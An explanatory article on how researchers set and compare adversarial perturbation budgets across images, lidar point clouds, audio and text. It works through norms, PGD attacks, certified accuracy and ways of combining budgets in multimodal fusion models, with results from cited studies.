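# Making perturbation budgets comparable across images, point clouds, audio and text

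## What a perturbation budget is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Researchers call the alteration a perturbation, and the largest one they allow the attacker is the perturbation budget, usually written ε. Without a limit, an attacker could replace a photograph of a dog with one of a cat, and a model that then answered "cat" would be correct. So a claim that a model is robust only covers perturbations up to some ε.

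For a single kind of input, or modality, choosing ε mostly means choosing a number. Many models now take several modalities at once, such as camera images, laser scans, sound and text, and their budgets have different units. Researchers have no agreed way to compare these budgets, and the method they choose can determine which input looks weakest.

### An image and a laser scan

The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) raised or lowered the photograph's pixel values by 0.007. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, had classified the original as a panda but classified the altered version as a gibbon, according to a caption in a later review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). On GoogLeNet's pixel scale, 0.007 is about the smallest change that an 8-bit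 image can record. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the same change is 1/255, or roughly 0.004.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a model's output. Take a model that multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have average magnitude m, and the attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction that increases the sum, the sum grows by ε × m × n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. With ε at 0.007 and an illustrative average weight magnitude of 0.01, the sum grows by about 10.5, though no single number has changed by more than 0.007. Neural networks are not linear models, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

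A lidar sensor measures distances with laser pulses and returns a point cloud, a list of positions in space. In *LiDAR-SHIELD*, Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2026) let an attacker move each point by at most 5, 7 or 10 centimetres, then measured how well two detectors still found objects in KITTI, a collection of real street scenes. PointPillars, which groups the points into vertical columns, kept 33.02% of its normal score at 5 centimetres and 10.59% at 10. SECOND, which sorts the points into small boxes called voxels, kept 90.91% at 5 centimetres and 65.48% at 10.

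Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022) had already used the 10-centimetre budget in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*. They studied eight detectors and traced the weakness of PointPillars to the way it combines neighbouring points. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, found recent detectors as vulnerable as their predecessors. In their tests, however, voxel-based detectors suffered more from moved points. They used other data sets, mostly other detectors and another attack, so the two results can both be right. But a ranking of detectors does not reliably hold under different test conditions, even when every budget is in the same unit.

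### Threat models and norms

A budget is one part of a threat model, which describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The budget falls under what the attacker can do. The attacker may want to cause any error, or one particular error. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the model, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about it and may only be able to send inputs and read the outputs.

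In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) insist on stating all this in advance, since otherwise nobody can prove a defence wrong. They also say that an attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the stated terms. For example, if developers claim that their defence withstands changes of l2 size up to 1.5, an attack that defeats it with a change of l-infinity size below 0.1 is worth knowing about, but it does not break the defence because the claim did not cover l-infinity.

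Those labels name norms. A norm is a rule that expresses the size of a whole change as a single number. For example, if an attacker changes four pixel values from 100, 120, 90 and 200 to 103, 120, 86 and 200, the change is (3, 0, −4, 0). The three usual norms measure it as follows.

- The l0 size is the number of entries that changed, which is 2.
- The l2 size is the Euclidean length, √(3² + 0² + 4² + 0²) = 5.
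- The l-infinity size is the largest single entry, ignoring its sign, which is 4.

If the attacker instead adds 2 to all four values, the l0 size rises to 4, the l2 size falls to 4 and the l-infinity size falls to 2. This second change is larger than the first by the l0 count but smaller by the other two norms. An l-infinity limit of 3 permits only the second change, while an l0 limit of 3 permits only the first. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the l-infinity norm as a maximum budget for each pixel, with no cap on how many pixels the attacker changes.

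The lidar budget above combines two norms. Gkillas and colleagues measure each point's movement by its Euclidean length and limit every point separately: ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for all i, where δᵢ is the displacement of point i. They call this an l2 attack, but across the cloud the limit works like l-infinity. If 10,000 points each move 10 centimetres, the l2 size of the whole change is √10,000 × 0.1 = 10 metres. Someone who read "l2, ε = 10 cm" as a limit on the entire cloud would think the attacker was far weaker than it is.

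### Finding the worst change within a budget

The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses the model's loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse, and the gradient of the loss, which shows how the loss changes when each input number changes slightly. The search has three steps.

1. Step up the loss: move the input a small distance α in the direction that makes the loss grow.
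2. Project back into the budget: if the total change now exceeds ε, replace it with the nearest change that does not.
3. Repeat from the new position.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) write one round for an l-infinity budget as xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL)), where L is the loss, ∇ₓL is its gradient and Π is the projection. This projection trims each number to within ε of its original value. With the lidar budget, the projection moves a point that is 14 centimetres from its original position back along the same line to 10 centimetres. Gkillas and colleagues run 40 rounds with steps of ε/30. With a 10-centimetre budget, each step is a third of a centimetre, so a point moving in a straight line would travel 13.3 centimetres without the projection. The panda attack is quicker because it takes a single step of size ε.

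A model's robust accuracy for a given budget is the share of inputs it still classifies correctly under attack. The measured figure depends on how good the attack is. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on softened labels, had cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then wrote better attacks that succeeded on every image. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, because a better attack may exist. Mądry and colleagues offer some reassurance about PGD, because when they restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images, the losses it reached clustered tightly. They concede that there could still be a much worse change that an attack following gradients would not find.

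Certified accuracy is the share of inputs for which it is proven that no change within the budget alters the model's correct answer. It is a lower bound on the model's true robust accuracy. NIST describes randomized smoothing as one way to obtain such proofs for l2 budgets. The model classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. If 50 of 100 test images are still classified correctly under PGD and 35 are certified for the same budget, between 35 and 50 of the images are robust.

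The budget also enters training. In adversarial training, developers attack the model while it learns and train it on the results. Mądry and colleagues express this as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The set S holds every change the budget allows, θ stands for the model's parameters, y is the correct label and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training against it. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried an early form on handwritten digits, where the error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The method takes a lot of computation, and NIST notes that it usually reduces accuracy on clean inputs. It also trains the model only against changes in S, so a developer who picks an unsuitable budget prepares the model for the wrong attacks.

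### Models with several inputs

A fusion model combines several modalities into one prediction. Early fusion merges the raw inputs, while late fusion processes each input separately before merging. Engineers hope that fusion improves safety as well as accuracy. If the camera fails, the lidar should compensate, since the two record much of the same scene and seldom fail together. Kim and Ghosh (2019) describe this reasoning in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, then show that a fusion model that is robust in the standard sense is not necessarily robust to problems in a single source.

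An attack that changes only one modality is a single-source attack. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines it for a model with k inputs. The attacker changes input i by at most ε, choosing the change that raises the loss most, and leaves the other k − 1 inputs alone. The paper tested models with three inputs on recognising actions, detecting objects and judging sentiment, and found that one corrupted input could outweigh two clean ones. Under the same attack, a model with three inputs did not reliably beat a model that had only the attacked input. However, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that fusion was usually more robust than a single sensor.

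Attackers can also change every modality at once, and NIST warns that defences designed for a single bad input are unlikely to withstand such attacks. An attack of this kind needs a rule for its total size. Wang and colleagues set separate budgets, giving each attacked sensor its own limit, ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ εᵢ, and allowing no budget to move between sensors. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) describes an attack that becomes stronger by moving budget to the modalities where it does most harm. Moving budget requires an exchange rate, which is the amount of change in one modality that counts as one unit of change in another.

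Wang and colleagues worked with camera images and lidar, and they call changes to the two "not directly comparable". They therefore measure the image budget, ε, in units of pixel intensity and the lidar budget, γ, in metres. This is careful, but it leaves open which sensor is more vulnerable. A detector might lose half its score at ε = 4 and also at γ = 0.2 metres. The same results would make the camera the weak point if 4 units of intensity count as equal to 0.1 metres, and the lidar if they count as equal to 0.4 metres.

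Wang and colleagues declined to set a rate for converting between intensity and metres, but a comparison in their appendix depends on one. They report that both inputs of one detector, AVOD, are very vulnerable and that its lidar input is "even more vulnerable". They also report that lidar attacks hurt AVOD more than they hurt a different family of detectors. That comparison needs no conversion rate, because both sets of attacks are measured in metres.

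### Three questions a budget may answer

How to convert a perturbation budget from one type of data to another depends on what the budget is for. Researchers use budgets to assess whether a person would notice a change, whether an attacker could make it, and how far the model is from failure.

Much of the work on images starts from whether people would notice the change. Mądry and colleagues say that the allowed changes should capture how similar two pictures look, and they use the l-infinity limit as a stand-in for that similarity, though it is only a loose match. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an attack with a budget of 8/255, a common choice for images. The altered images scored 0.067 on average on LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look. Cropping two pixels and resizing scored 0.074, and resaving the image as a nearly lossless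 JPEG scored 0.006. The change was therefore small, but it was visible on close inspection in a minority of the images. A budget meant to settle whether people notice a change should be measured by human perception, for example as the share of viewers who spot the difference.

Whether an attacker could make the change is a separate matter. NIST describes printed eyeglass frames that fool face recognition and black and white stickers that fool a classifier of road signs. Anyone can see the frames and stickers, but these attackers are limited by which surfaces they can reach and whether the attack still works from a new angle or in different light. Carlini and colleagues point out that in malware detection the change need not be small, as long as the program still does its damage. Nobody would see the change to the panda image, but making it requires control over the exact numbers the model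 receives, which a person with a sticker does not have. Suitable measures here are the sticker's area in square centimetres, money, or access to the system.

The third question involves neither a viewer nor a realistic attacker. Carlini and colleagues give two common definitions of robustness. The first is the worst loss within a fixed ε. The second sets no budget and is the size of the smallest change that causes an error, averaged over many inputs. The second suits an engineer who wants to know how much margin a model has, because it measures distance to failure directly. But that distance is still in intensity for the camera and in metres for the lidar, so comparing them requires a common scale, such as multiples of each sensor's ordinary noise. The scale can't be based on the damage itself, because setting ε and γ so that each lowers the model's accuracy by ten points would make the two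 sensors appear equally weak for any model.

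## How change is measured in images, point clouds, audio and text

Every rule for converting between changes in pixels and changes in metres starts from a measure of change within each modality. All of these measures leave out something that matters, and any conversion based on them leaves it out too.

### Images

A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Image files usually store them as whole numbers from 0 to 255, while models work on a scale from 0 to 1, so budgets appear as fractions such as 8/255. The usual measure of a perturbation is its l-infinity size, the largest change to any one number. With a budget of 1/255, an attacker can raise or lower each number by one level or leave it alone. A budget of 4/255 allows changes of up to four levels in either direction, or 1.6% of the range.

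Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, tested budgets from 1/255 to 16/255 on Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures and videos. They had full access to the model and tried to make it mistake one picture for another, such as a dog for a cat. They counted an attack as successful only if the model named the new object, confirmed that it was there and denied that the original was. The success rate was 8.7% at 2/255, 38.2% at 4/255 and 72% at 16/255. On video, it was 35.9% at only 1/255, which may be partly because a video gives the attacker many more numbers to change under the same limit.

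Researchers differ on which budget is normal. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses 4/255 but describes 8/255 as common for everyday photographs. The choice greatly affects the results. *TAME* (2026), a defence for models that handle both images and text, had an average robust accuracy across 11 data sets of 53.1% at 1/255, 45.1% at 2/255 and 28.8% at 4/255.

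According to *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), Goodfellow and colleagues originally chose the l-infinity limit because pixels have limited precision. A change smaller than that precision, 1/255 for an 8-bit image, should not alter what the picture shows. This argument does not cover larger budgets such as 4/255 or 8/255, which rest on a looser judgement that people will not notice the change.

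The measure also treats every part of a picture alike, though a change of eight levels that disappears in grass may be visible in a clear sky. *VIP* (2025), which attacks vision-language models to keep them from reading private details in images, found that changes show most in flat, uniform regions. Its attack with no fixed limit produced better-looking images than a version with a limit of 0.2. The measure can also give a large value to a change that hardly anyone will notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change the values along a sharp edge by 100 levels or more.

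### Point clouds

An attacker can move, delete or add points in a lidar scan. Displacement per point measures only the movement, because a deleted or added point is missing from either the altered scan or the original. Researchers therefore also measure the distance between the two scans by matching each point to its nearest neighbour in the other scan.

The most common such measure is the Chamfer distance. Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, define it for an original cloud P and an altered cloud Q as follows, where |P| and |Q| are the numbers of points:

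D_C = (1/|P|) Σ over p in P of min over q in Q of ‖p − q‖₂² + (1/|Q|) Σ over q in Q of min over p in P of ‖q − p‖₂²

The Chamfer distance between an original and an altered point cloud is the sum of two averages. The first is the average squared distance from each original point to its nearest altered point, and the second is the average squared distance from each altered point to its nearest original point. If positions are in metres, the result is in square metres. Some definitions leave out the squaring, so two published Chamfer distances may not be in the same unit.

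The Hausdorff distance uses the same nearest neighbours but keeps only the largest gap:

D_H = max( max over p in P of min over q in Q of ‖p − q‖₂ , max over q in Q of min over p in P of ‖q − p‖₂ )

Take three points in a row, at 0, 1 and 2 metres along a line. If the third moves 10 centimetres sideways, it ends up 0.1 metres from its nearest original point and the other two gaps are zero. Each average is (0 + 0 + 0.01)/3, so the Chamfer distance is about 0.0067. The Hausdorff distance is 0.1 metres. Other changes to the same three points compare like this:

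| Change | Chamfer distance (m²) | Hausdorff distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Move the third point 10 cm sideways | 0.0067 | 0.1 |
| Move all three points 10 cm sideways | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Add a fourth point 10 cm beside the third | 0.0025 | 0.1 |
| Delete the third point | 0.33 | 1 |

The Hausdorff distance is the same whether one point moves or all of them do. The Chamfer distance distinguishes these cases, but it can be small even when a single point moves far. If no point moves more than ε, the Chamfer distance is at most 2ε², which is 0.02 when ε is 10 centimetres. But in a cloud of 10,000 points, one point could move 10 metres and the Chamfer distance would still be at most 0.02.

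Neither distance reflects whether the changed points matter to the model. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues attacked the SECOND detector in simulated streets. Deleting the most influential 1% of points gave a Chamfer distance of 0.070 and left the detector with 91.77% of its normal score. Moving points by up to 10 centimetres gave a smaller distance, 0.015, but left the detector with only 73.20% of its normal score.

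Using the Chamfer distance as a budget would therefore produce some odd rankings. With a cap of 0.01, the most harmful tested setting within the budget would be adding 300 points, which left SECOND with 77.09% of its score. Raising the cap to 0.016 would also allow the 10-centimetre movement, which would then be the most harmful.

### Moving, deleting and adding points

Gkillas and colleagues built LiDAR-SHIELD to run the same attacks on different lidar models. Each model stays in its own software environment, and the tool reaches it through three web addresses. One returns a description of the model, another returns its predictions, and the third returns its gradients, which only white-box attacks use. Researchers can therefore test a new model without rewriting the attack code.

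The detection tests used KITTI and 3,000 frames from CARLA, a driving simulator. The table shows what percentage of its normal score each detector kept.

| Attack | SECOND, KITTI | PointPillars, KITTI | SECOND, CARLA | PointPillars, CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move points by up to 10 cm | 65.48 | 10.59 | 73.21 | 3.46 |
| Delete 1.5% of points | 67.98 | 57.40 | 85.32 | 80.02 |
| Add 300 points, each shifted by up to 50 cm | 65.28 | 75.83 | 78.46 | 93.90 |

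PointPillars almost stops working when points are moved, but it withstands added points better than SECOND does on both data sets and at all three budgets. Which detector is weaker therefore depends on the kind of change. The CARLA results for SECOND mostly match those of Anagnostopoulos and colleagues to within 0.01 points, and the two teams share members, so the results should not count as independent confirmation.

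The results for added points also show that the attack can miss the worst case. On KITTI, SECOND kept 65.28% of its score when added points could shift by 50 centimetres, but 71.12% when they could shift by 70. A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows, so the attack must have missed more damaging changes at 70 centimetres. Gkillas and colleagues suggest that the larger shifts moved the new points away from the regions that matter most.

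Chandorkar and colleagues found the opposite pattern both when points were added and when they were moved. On nuScenes, a collection of street scans, PointPillars lost 85.4% of its score for cars when points were added, while CenterPoint, which uses voxels, lost 3.9%.

They also asked whether a denser scan protects a detector, and concluded that density and robustness are largely unrelated. The nuScenes sensor has 32 laser beams, while the sensor behind Waymo, another street data set, has 64. The sparser scans were fragile when the attacker deleted points, but the denser scans didn't protect against moved points. Moving points cut CenterPoint's car score by 65.5% on nuScenes and 91.0% on Waymo, and cut PointPillars' score by about 10% on both.

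Chandorkar and colleagues argue that a denser cloud gives an attacker more to manipulate, but the comparison doesn't show whether they are right, because the two data sets differ in more than their number of beams. For most pairs of detector and attack, objects with more points were harder to attack. Still, the same limit on each point's movement allows a larger total change in a denser cloud. If one scan has twice as many points as another and each point may move 10 centimetres, the largest allowed change is √2 times as large in l2 norm, although the stated budget is the same.

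### Audio

Digital audio is a list of samples, each recording the height of the sound wave at one instant, usually on a scale from −1 to 1. The simplest budget limits the change to any one sample, as the l-infinity limit does for pixels. *Muting Whisper* (2024) describes a 0.64-second sound that an attacker plays before someone's speech to stop the speech recogniser Whisper from transcribing it. The sound has a maximum amplitude of 0.02.

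Engineers often convert amplitudes to decibels, a logarithmic scale. An amplitude a, as a fraction of the maximum, is 20 × log₁₀(a) decibels, so an amplitude of 0.02 is about −34 decibels. Halving the amplitude subtracts about 6 decibels.

Sample amplitude is a poor guide to what people hear. A listener may hear a faint hum during a pause but miss a louder one under speech. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hearing the Unspoken* that the ear responds to energy rather than the size of individual samples, so they used a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, meaning the added sound has at most a hundredth of the speech's energy. Their attack uses a language model to predict what the speaker will say next, then prepares a disturbance for those words. It raised the recogniser's word error rate, roughly the number of mistakes per 100 words, from 2.05% to 35.63%. A ratio for a whole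 stretch of speech still doesn't account for the noise's timing or pitch, which both affect whether people hear it.

Pitch is easier to see in a spectrogram, a chart of a sound's energy at each frequency over time. Many speech recognisers use one as their input. To make the common mel version, software follows these steps:

1. Cut the waveform into short frames.
2. Measure the energy at each frequency in each frame.
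3. Group the frequencies into mel bands, which follow the way people perceive pitch.
4. Take logarithms, because perceived loudness is roughly logarithmic.

The last step makes quiet bands very sensitive to added noise. Suppose speech has an energy of 1 in one band and 0.0001 in another, and an attacker's noise adds 0.01 to each. The loud band rises by 0.04 decibels and the quiet band by 20. *Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (2022) found that perturbations made on the waveform spread unevenly across the mel bands.

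Measuring change on the spectrogram is a problem because a change too small to see may still be audible. *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes an attacker who makes such changes to spectrograms and rebuilds waveforms from them. The paper raises the question of whether a listener would hear the difference.

### Text

A character either changes or stays the same, so text has no equivalent of raising a pixel by one level. The standard measure of change is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into another. Researchers can count these edits in characters or in whole words.

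*Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) used a budget of one character for text and 2/255 for images. It tested CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions and can also sort text into categories. When an attacker could change one character, CLIP classified 44.5% of news articles correctly. Training on altered text raised this to 63.3%.

The number of edits is a poor measure of how much a text's meaning changes. Replacing one letter in "The drug is now safe" gives "The drug is not safe", which reverses the meaning. Misspelling "now" as "nwo" takes two edits, but any reader will still understand the sentence.

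Changing any word in a sentence can change its meaning because a sentence has only a few words, whereas changing one pixel out of thousands rarely changes what a picture shows. Counting changed characters doesn't reliably measure a change in meaning, since spelling is mostly arbitrary and words that look alike need not have related meanings. Counting changed words has the same weakness. Replacing "film" with "movie" and replacing "now" with "not" are both one-word edits, but the first usually preserves the meaning and the second usually doesn't.

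A third approach compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent words or sentences, usually by cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖₂ × ‖v‖₂), which equals 1 when two embeddings u and v point in the same direction. Attackers who replace words often accept only replacements with a high similarity. But models learn embeddings largely from the contexts in which words appear, so opposites such as "hot" and "cold", which appear in similar contexts, can have a high similarity too. Abad Rocamora and colleagues chose character edits because of this problem, citing a study in which 56.5% of word-level attacks changed the meaning of the sentence.

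Character edits also need a safeguard, because changing one letter can turn the name of one object into another. A model that then draws the second object has made no mistake. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore banned training edits that create a new English word. Training CLIP's text encoder without the ban lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 74.7% to 65.5%, and training with the ban lowered it less. A plausible reason is that training without the ban teaches the model to treat captions about different things as equivalent. However, the ban would not catch an edit that changes a dose from 100 mg to 10 mg, because that edit creates no new English word.

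### Where the limit applies

An input goes through several processing steps before a model makes a prediction, and a limit at one step becomes a different limit at the next. Image normalization gives a simple example. Many image models subtract an average from each colour value and divide by a standard deviation. SecML's *Evasion Attacks on ImageNet*, a tutorial for a security-testing library, uses an average of 0.485 and a standard deviation of 0.229 for red:

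z = (x − 0.485) / 0.229

Suppose the budget lets the original value x change by up to 8/255, or 0.0314. The average cancels out when comparing two values, so the normalized red value z can change by up to 0.0314 / 0.229 = 0.137. Green and blue have standard deviations of 0.224 and 0.225, so the same budget gives them limits of 0.140 and 0.139.

If a researcher applies 8/255 to z instead, the original red value can change by only 0.0314 × 0.229 = 0.0072, or 1.8 levels out of 255. An 8-bit file stores only whole levels, so the largest change it can record is one level. Two papers could both report an l-infinity budget of 8/255 even though one allows changes more than four times as large as the other.

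Someone who applied a limit of 4/255 after normalization would in effect be testing at about 1/255. The defence in *TAME* has an accuracy of 53.1% at 1/255, compared with 28.8% at 4/255. SecML avoids this problem by applying its limits before normalization. Zhang and colleagues rewrote their models' image-preparation steps so that they could calculate gradients back to the original pixels and set the limit there.

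Clipping can also shrink a change. If an attack adds 8 to a pixel with the value 250, the software cuts the result from 258 to 255, so the actual change is 5. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (2020) points out that tests with random noise can therefore use less than their stated budget, and it provides a way to rescale the noise so that it has the intended size after clipping.

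For lidar, the corresponding choice is between the raw points and a range image, in which each pixel records the distance to the nearest surface in one direction. Many models that label every point in a scan first convert the scan into a range image. Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation*, attacked one such model. Without an attack, the model scored 0.527, where 1 would mean that the predicted regions matched the true ones exactly. The score fell to 0.444 when they moved the raw points and to 0.365 when they changed the range image.

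They attribute the gap to the conversion, which rounds off positions and so weakens changes to the raw points. The range images in one of their data sets have 1,800 columns. If the columns cover a full circle, each is about 10 centimetres wide at a distance of 30 metres. A point that moves 5 centimetres sideways has a roughly even chance of staying in its column, and its recorded distance changes by less than a tenth of a millimetre. If it moves 5 centimetres towards the sensor instead, its recorded distance changes by the full 5 centimetres. But the two attacks allow different sets of changes, so part of the gap may come from the size of the budgets rather than the stage.

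LiDAR-SHIELD uses both stages. Its budgets for detection apply to the raw points and are measured in centimetres, while its budgets for labelling points apply to the values in the range image, with l-infinity limits of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Attacks at the 0.5 limit cut one model's score on real street scans from 64.7 to 34.7. Comparing that result with the 10-centimetre detection results can't show which task is easier to disrupt, because the limits apply to different quantities. An attacker who can only place objects in the street or interfere with the laser also can't directly control the range image.

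Language models similarly convert text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, before processing it. A single typo can split one familiar token into several unfamiliar ones, so a budget of one character can allow several token changes.

In audio, a defence that works when the limit is set on changes to the waveform can fail when it is set on changes to features computed from the recording. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a separate speech model to compute these features, altered them by up to a tenth of their own size, and used a second network to turn them back into sound. They prepared this attack and an ordinary PGD attack on the waveform using an undefended version of Whisper, then tested both on a version adversarially trained on waveform changes. That version's word error rate was 5.72% on clean speech, 8.69% under the waveform attack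 and 71.26% under the feature attack.

The feature attack did not limit changes to the waveform. The second network generates every sample from scratch, so the new recording may differ from the original by far more than the defence's training allowed for. By the standard of Carlini and colleagues, an attack outside the stated limits does not break a defence. The attack should worry the recogniser's users only if the rebuilt speech still sounds like the original, and neither the waveform budget nor the feature budget measures that.

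## Combining separate budgets into one, and what a change of units does

An attack on a video classifier can alter the frames, the soundtrack or both. A budget for the whole attack must specify how much a change to one reduces the change allowed to the other. The change to the frames is δᵥ, with limit εᵥ, and the change to the soundtrack is δₐ, with limit εₐ. There are four main ways to bound the two changes together.

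- Separate budgets require ‖δᵥ‖ ≤ εᵥ and ‖δₐ‖ ≤ εₐ. The attacker may use both limits in full.
- A single l2 limit treats the two inputs as one long list of numbers and requires √(‖δᵥ‖₂² + ‖δₐ‖₂²) ≤ ε.
- A weighted norm first divides each change by its own limit: √((‖δᵥ‖₂/εᵥ)² + (‖δₐ‖₂/εₐ)²) ≤ 1.
- A split lets the attacker choose a share β between 0 and 1, then requires ‖δᵥ‖ ≤ βεᵥ and ‖δₐ‖ ≤ (1 − β)εₐ. The shares sum to one.

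Suppose every limit is 1 and the attacker changes both modalities by the same l2 amount. The largest amount allowed is 1 under separate budgets, about 0.71 under the single l2 limit or the weighted norm, and 0.5 under a split. With the same εᵥ and εₐ, the weighted norm permits everything that a split permits, and separate budgets permit everything that the weighted norm permits. Two papers could therefore report the same pair of limits but describe attackers of quite different strength.

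Separate budgets are the simplest to state. *Band Together* (2026), which studies attacks that promote items to many users, sets one limit for the image embedding and another for the text embedding. The limits can also be counts, such as ten pixels and two words. But separate budgets make proofs harder. *MMCert* (2024) reports that certified defences designed for one modality perform poorly when researchers extend them to several, mainly because the set of allowed changes no longer has a simple form.

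The l-infinity norm is a special case because the attacker cannot trade a smaller change in one modality for a larger change in another. If no number in the joined input may change by more than ε, each modality has its own limit of ε.

Under the split, the exchange rate is constant, since giving up a tenth of εᵥ always allows another tenth of εₐ. Under the weighted norm, it varies. An attacker who uses 10% of εₐ can still use 99.5% of εᵥ, while one who uses 90% of εₐ can use only 44%. Separate budgets need an exchange rate only when someone uses them to judge which modality is weaker.

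### Choosing the weights

Even a single input can have features with different units, such as a credit applicant's age and income, and one limit for both makes little sense. In *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021) studied features of computer programs, credit applicants and social-media accounts. They replaced ‖δ‖ ≤ ε with ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε, where Ω is a matrix that can rescale and combine the features.

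They tried several versions of Ω. One uses the covariance of the data, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. If the features are uncorrelated, this divides each change by the feature's standard deviation. Another version allows larger changes to features that correlate more strongly with the correct label. For malware, they also tried allowing changes only to features that known attacks can affect.

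Erdemir and colleagues then trained malware detectors with each version of the norm and tested them on program files that attackers' tools had altered. All the weighted versions outperformed the unweighted one. This is a good test because the attacks changed real files and had no norm limit, so the choice of norm could not favour any defence. The choice did affect training, where the researchers matched the methods by average unweighted l2 perturbation size.

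Covariance weights cancel a change of units. If someone converts ages from years to months, the changes and the standard deviation both grow twelvefold, so their ratio stays the same. Weights based on correlation do not adjust, because a correlation is the same in years and months. With those weights, the same numerical limit would then allow only a twelfth of the change in age, unless someone standardised the features first.

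### Attacks that mix two kinds of change

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied an attack with the same form as a split. Their attacker makes two kinds of change to one image, using a share β of one budget and 1 − β of the other. For example, one budget may allow rotating a photograph by up to 30 degrees and shifting it by up to 3 pixels, while the other allows adding noise of up to 4/255. With equal shares, the attacker may rotate the photograph by up to 15 degrees, shift it by up to 1.5 pixels and add noise of up to 2/255.

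Mixing two kinds of norm-limited noise provably gives no advantage against a linear classifier. The mixed attack's effect is a weighted average, β times the effect of one attack plus (1 − β) times the effect of the other, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. By the same argument, an attacker who can split a budget across modalities can do no better against a linear fusion model than to use all of it on one modality.

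Mixing two kinds of change sometimes helped attackers a lot against neural networks. Tramèr and Boneh measured accuracy against an attacker who picks the more harmful kind of change for each image, then against one who can combine both kinds. In the table, the limit on l1 noise applies to the sum of the absolute values of the changes.

| Images | Kinds of change | Accuracy, one kind per image (%) | Accuracy, mixing allowed (%) |
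|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | l-infinity noise; rotation and shift | 83.8 | 62.6 |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | l-infinity noise; rotation and shift | 65.7 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | l-infinity noise; l1 noise | 61.1 | 58.0 |

Mixing the two kinds of noise gained little, and Tramèr and Boneh take this as a sign that the networks are close to linear near the data. Rotation differs because it moves features instead of adding something to them. Moving an important feature a short way can do as much harm as moving it far, which leaves some of the budget for noise.

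Fusion models could have the same weakness. If the first half of an audio budget causes most of the errors, the attacker would do better to use the other half on vision. Testing each modality alone would then overstate a model's robustness to a split attack. Tramèr and Boneh also construct an extreme case with two kinds of noise. One nonlinear classifier is wrong at most 35% of the time against either kind alone, but no classifier can do better than guessing against the mixture.

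### A worked example

Suppose a linear fusion model classifies a video clip correctly with a margin of 1, so its score is 1 above the level at which the answer changes. The gradient of the score has an l2 norm of 2 for vision and 5 for audio. An l2 change of one unit can therefore lower the score by at most 2 if it is made to vision and at most 5 if it is made to audio.

For a linear model, the smallest l2 change that reaches the decision boundary is the margin divided by the gradient's l2 norm. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) prove this as part of a more general result in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*. With a margin of 1 and gradient norms of 2 for vision and 5 for audio, the smallest change is 1/2 = 0.5 for vision alone and 1/5 = 0.2 for audio alone. If the attacker may change both under one l2 limit, the gradient norm is √(2² + 5²) =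 √29, so the smallest joint change is 1/√29, or about 0.186. The best attack changes vision by 0.069 and audio by 0.172, in proportion to the two gradients.

The form of the budget also affects the result. If both modalities have the same limit, the attacker can cause an error once it reaches these values:

| Form of budget | Smallest limit that allows an error |
|---|---|
| Vision only | 0.5 |
| Audio only | 0.2 |
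| Split | 0.2 |
| One l2 limit on both | 0.186 |
| Separate budgets | 0.143 |

The calculation can also be a fair guide to the effect of small perturbations on real networks. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) show that the loss rises by roughly ε times a norm of its gradient, and their experiments closely matched such predictions.

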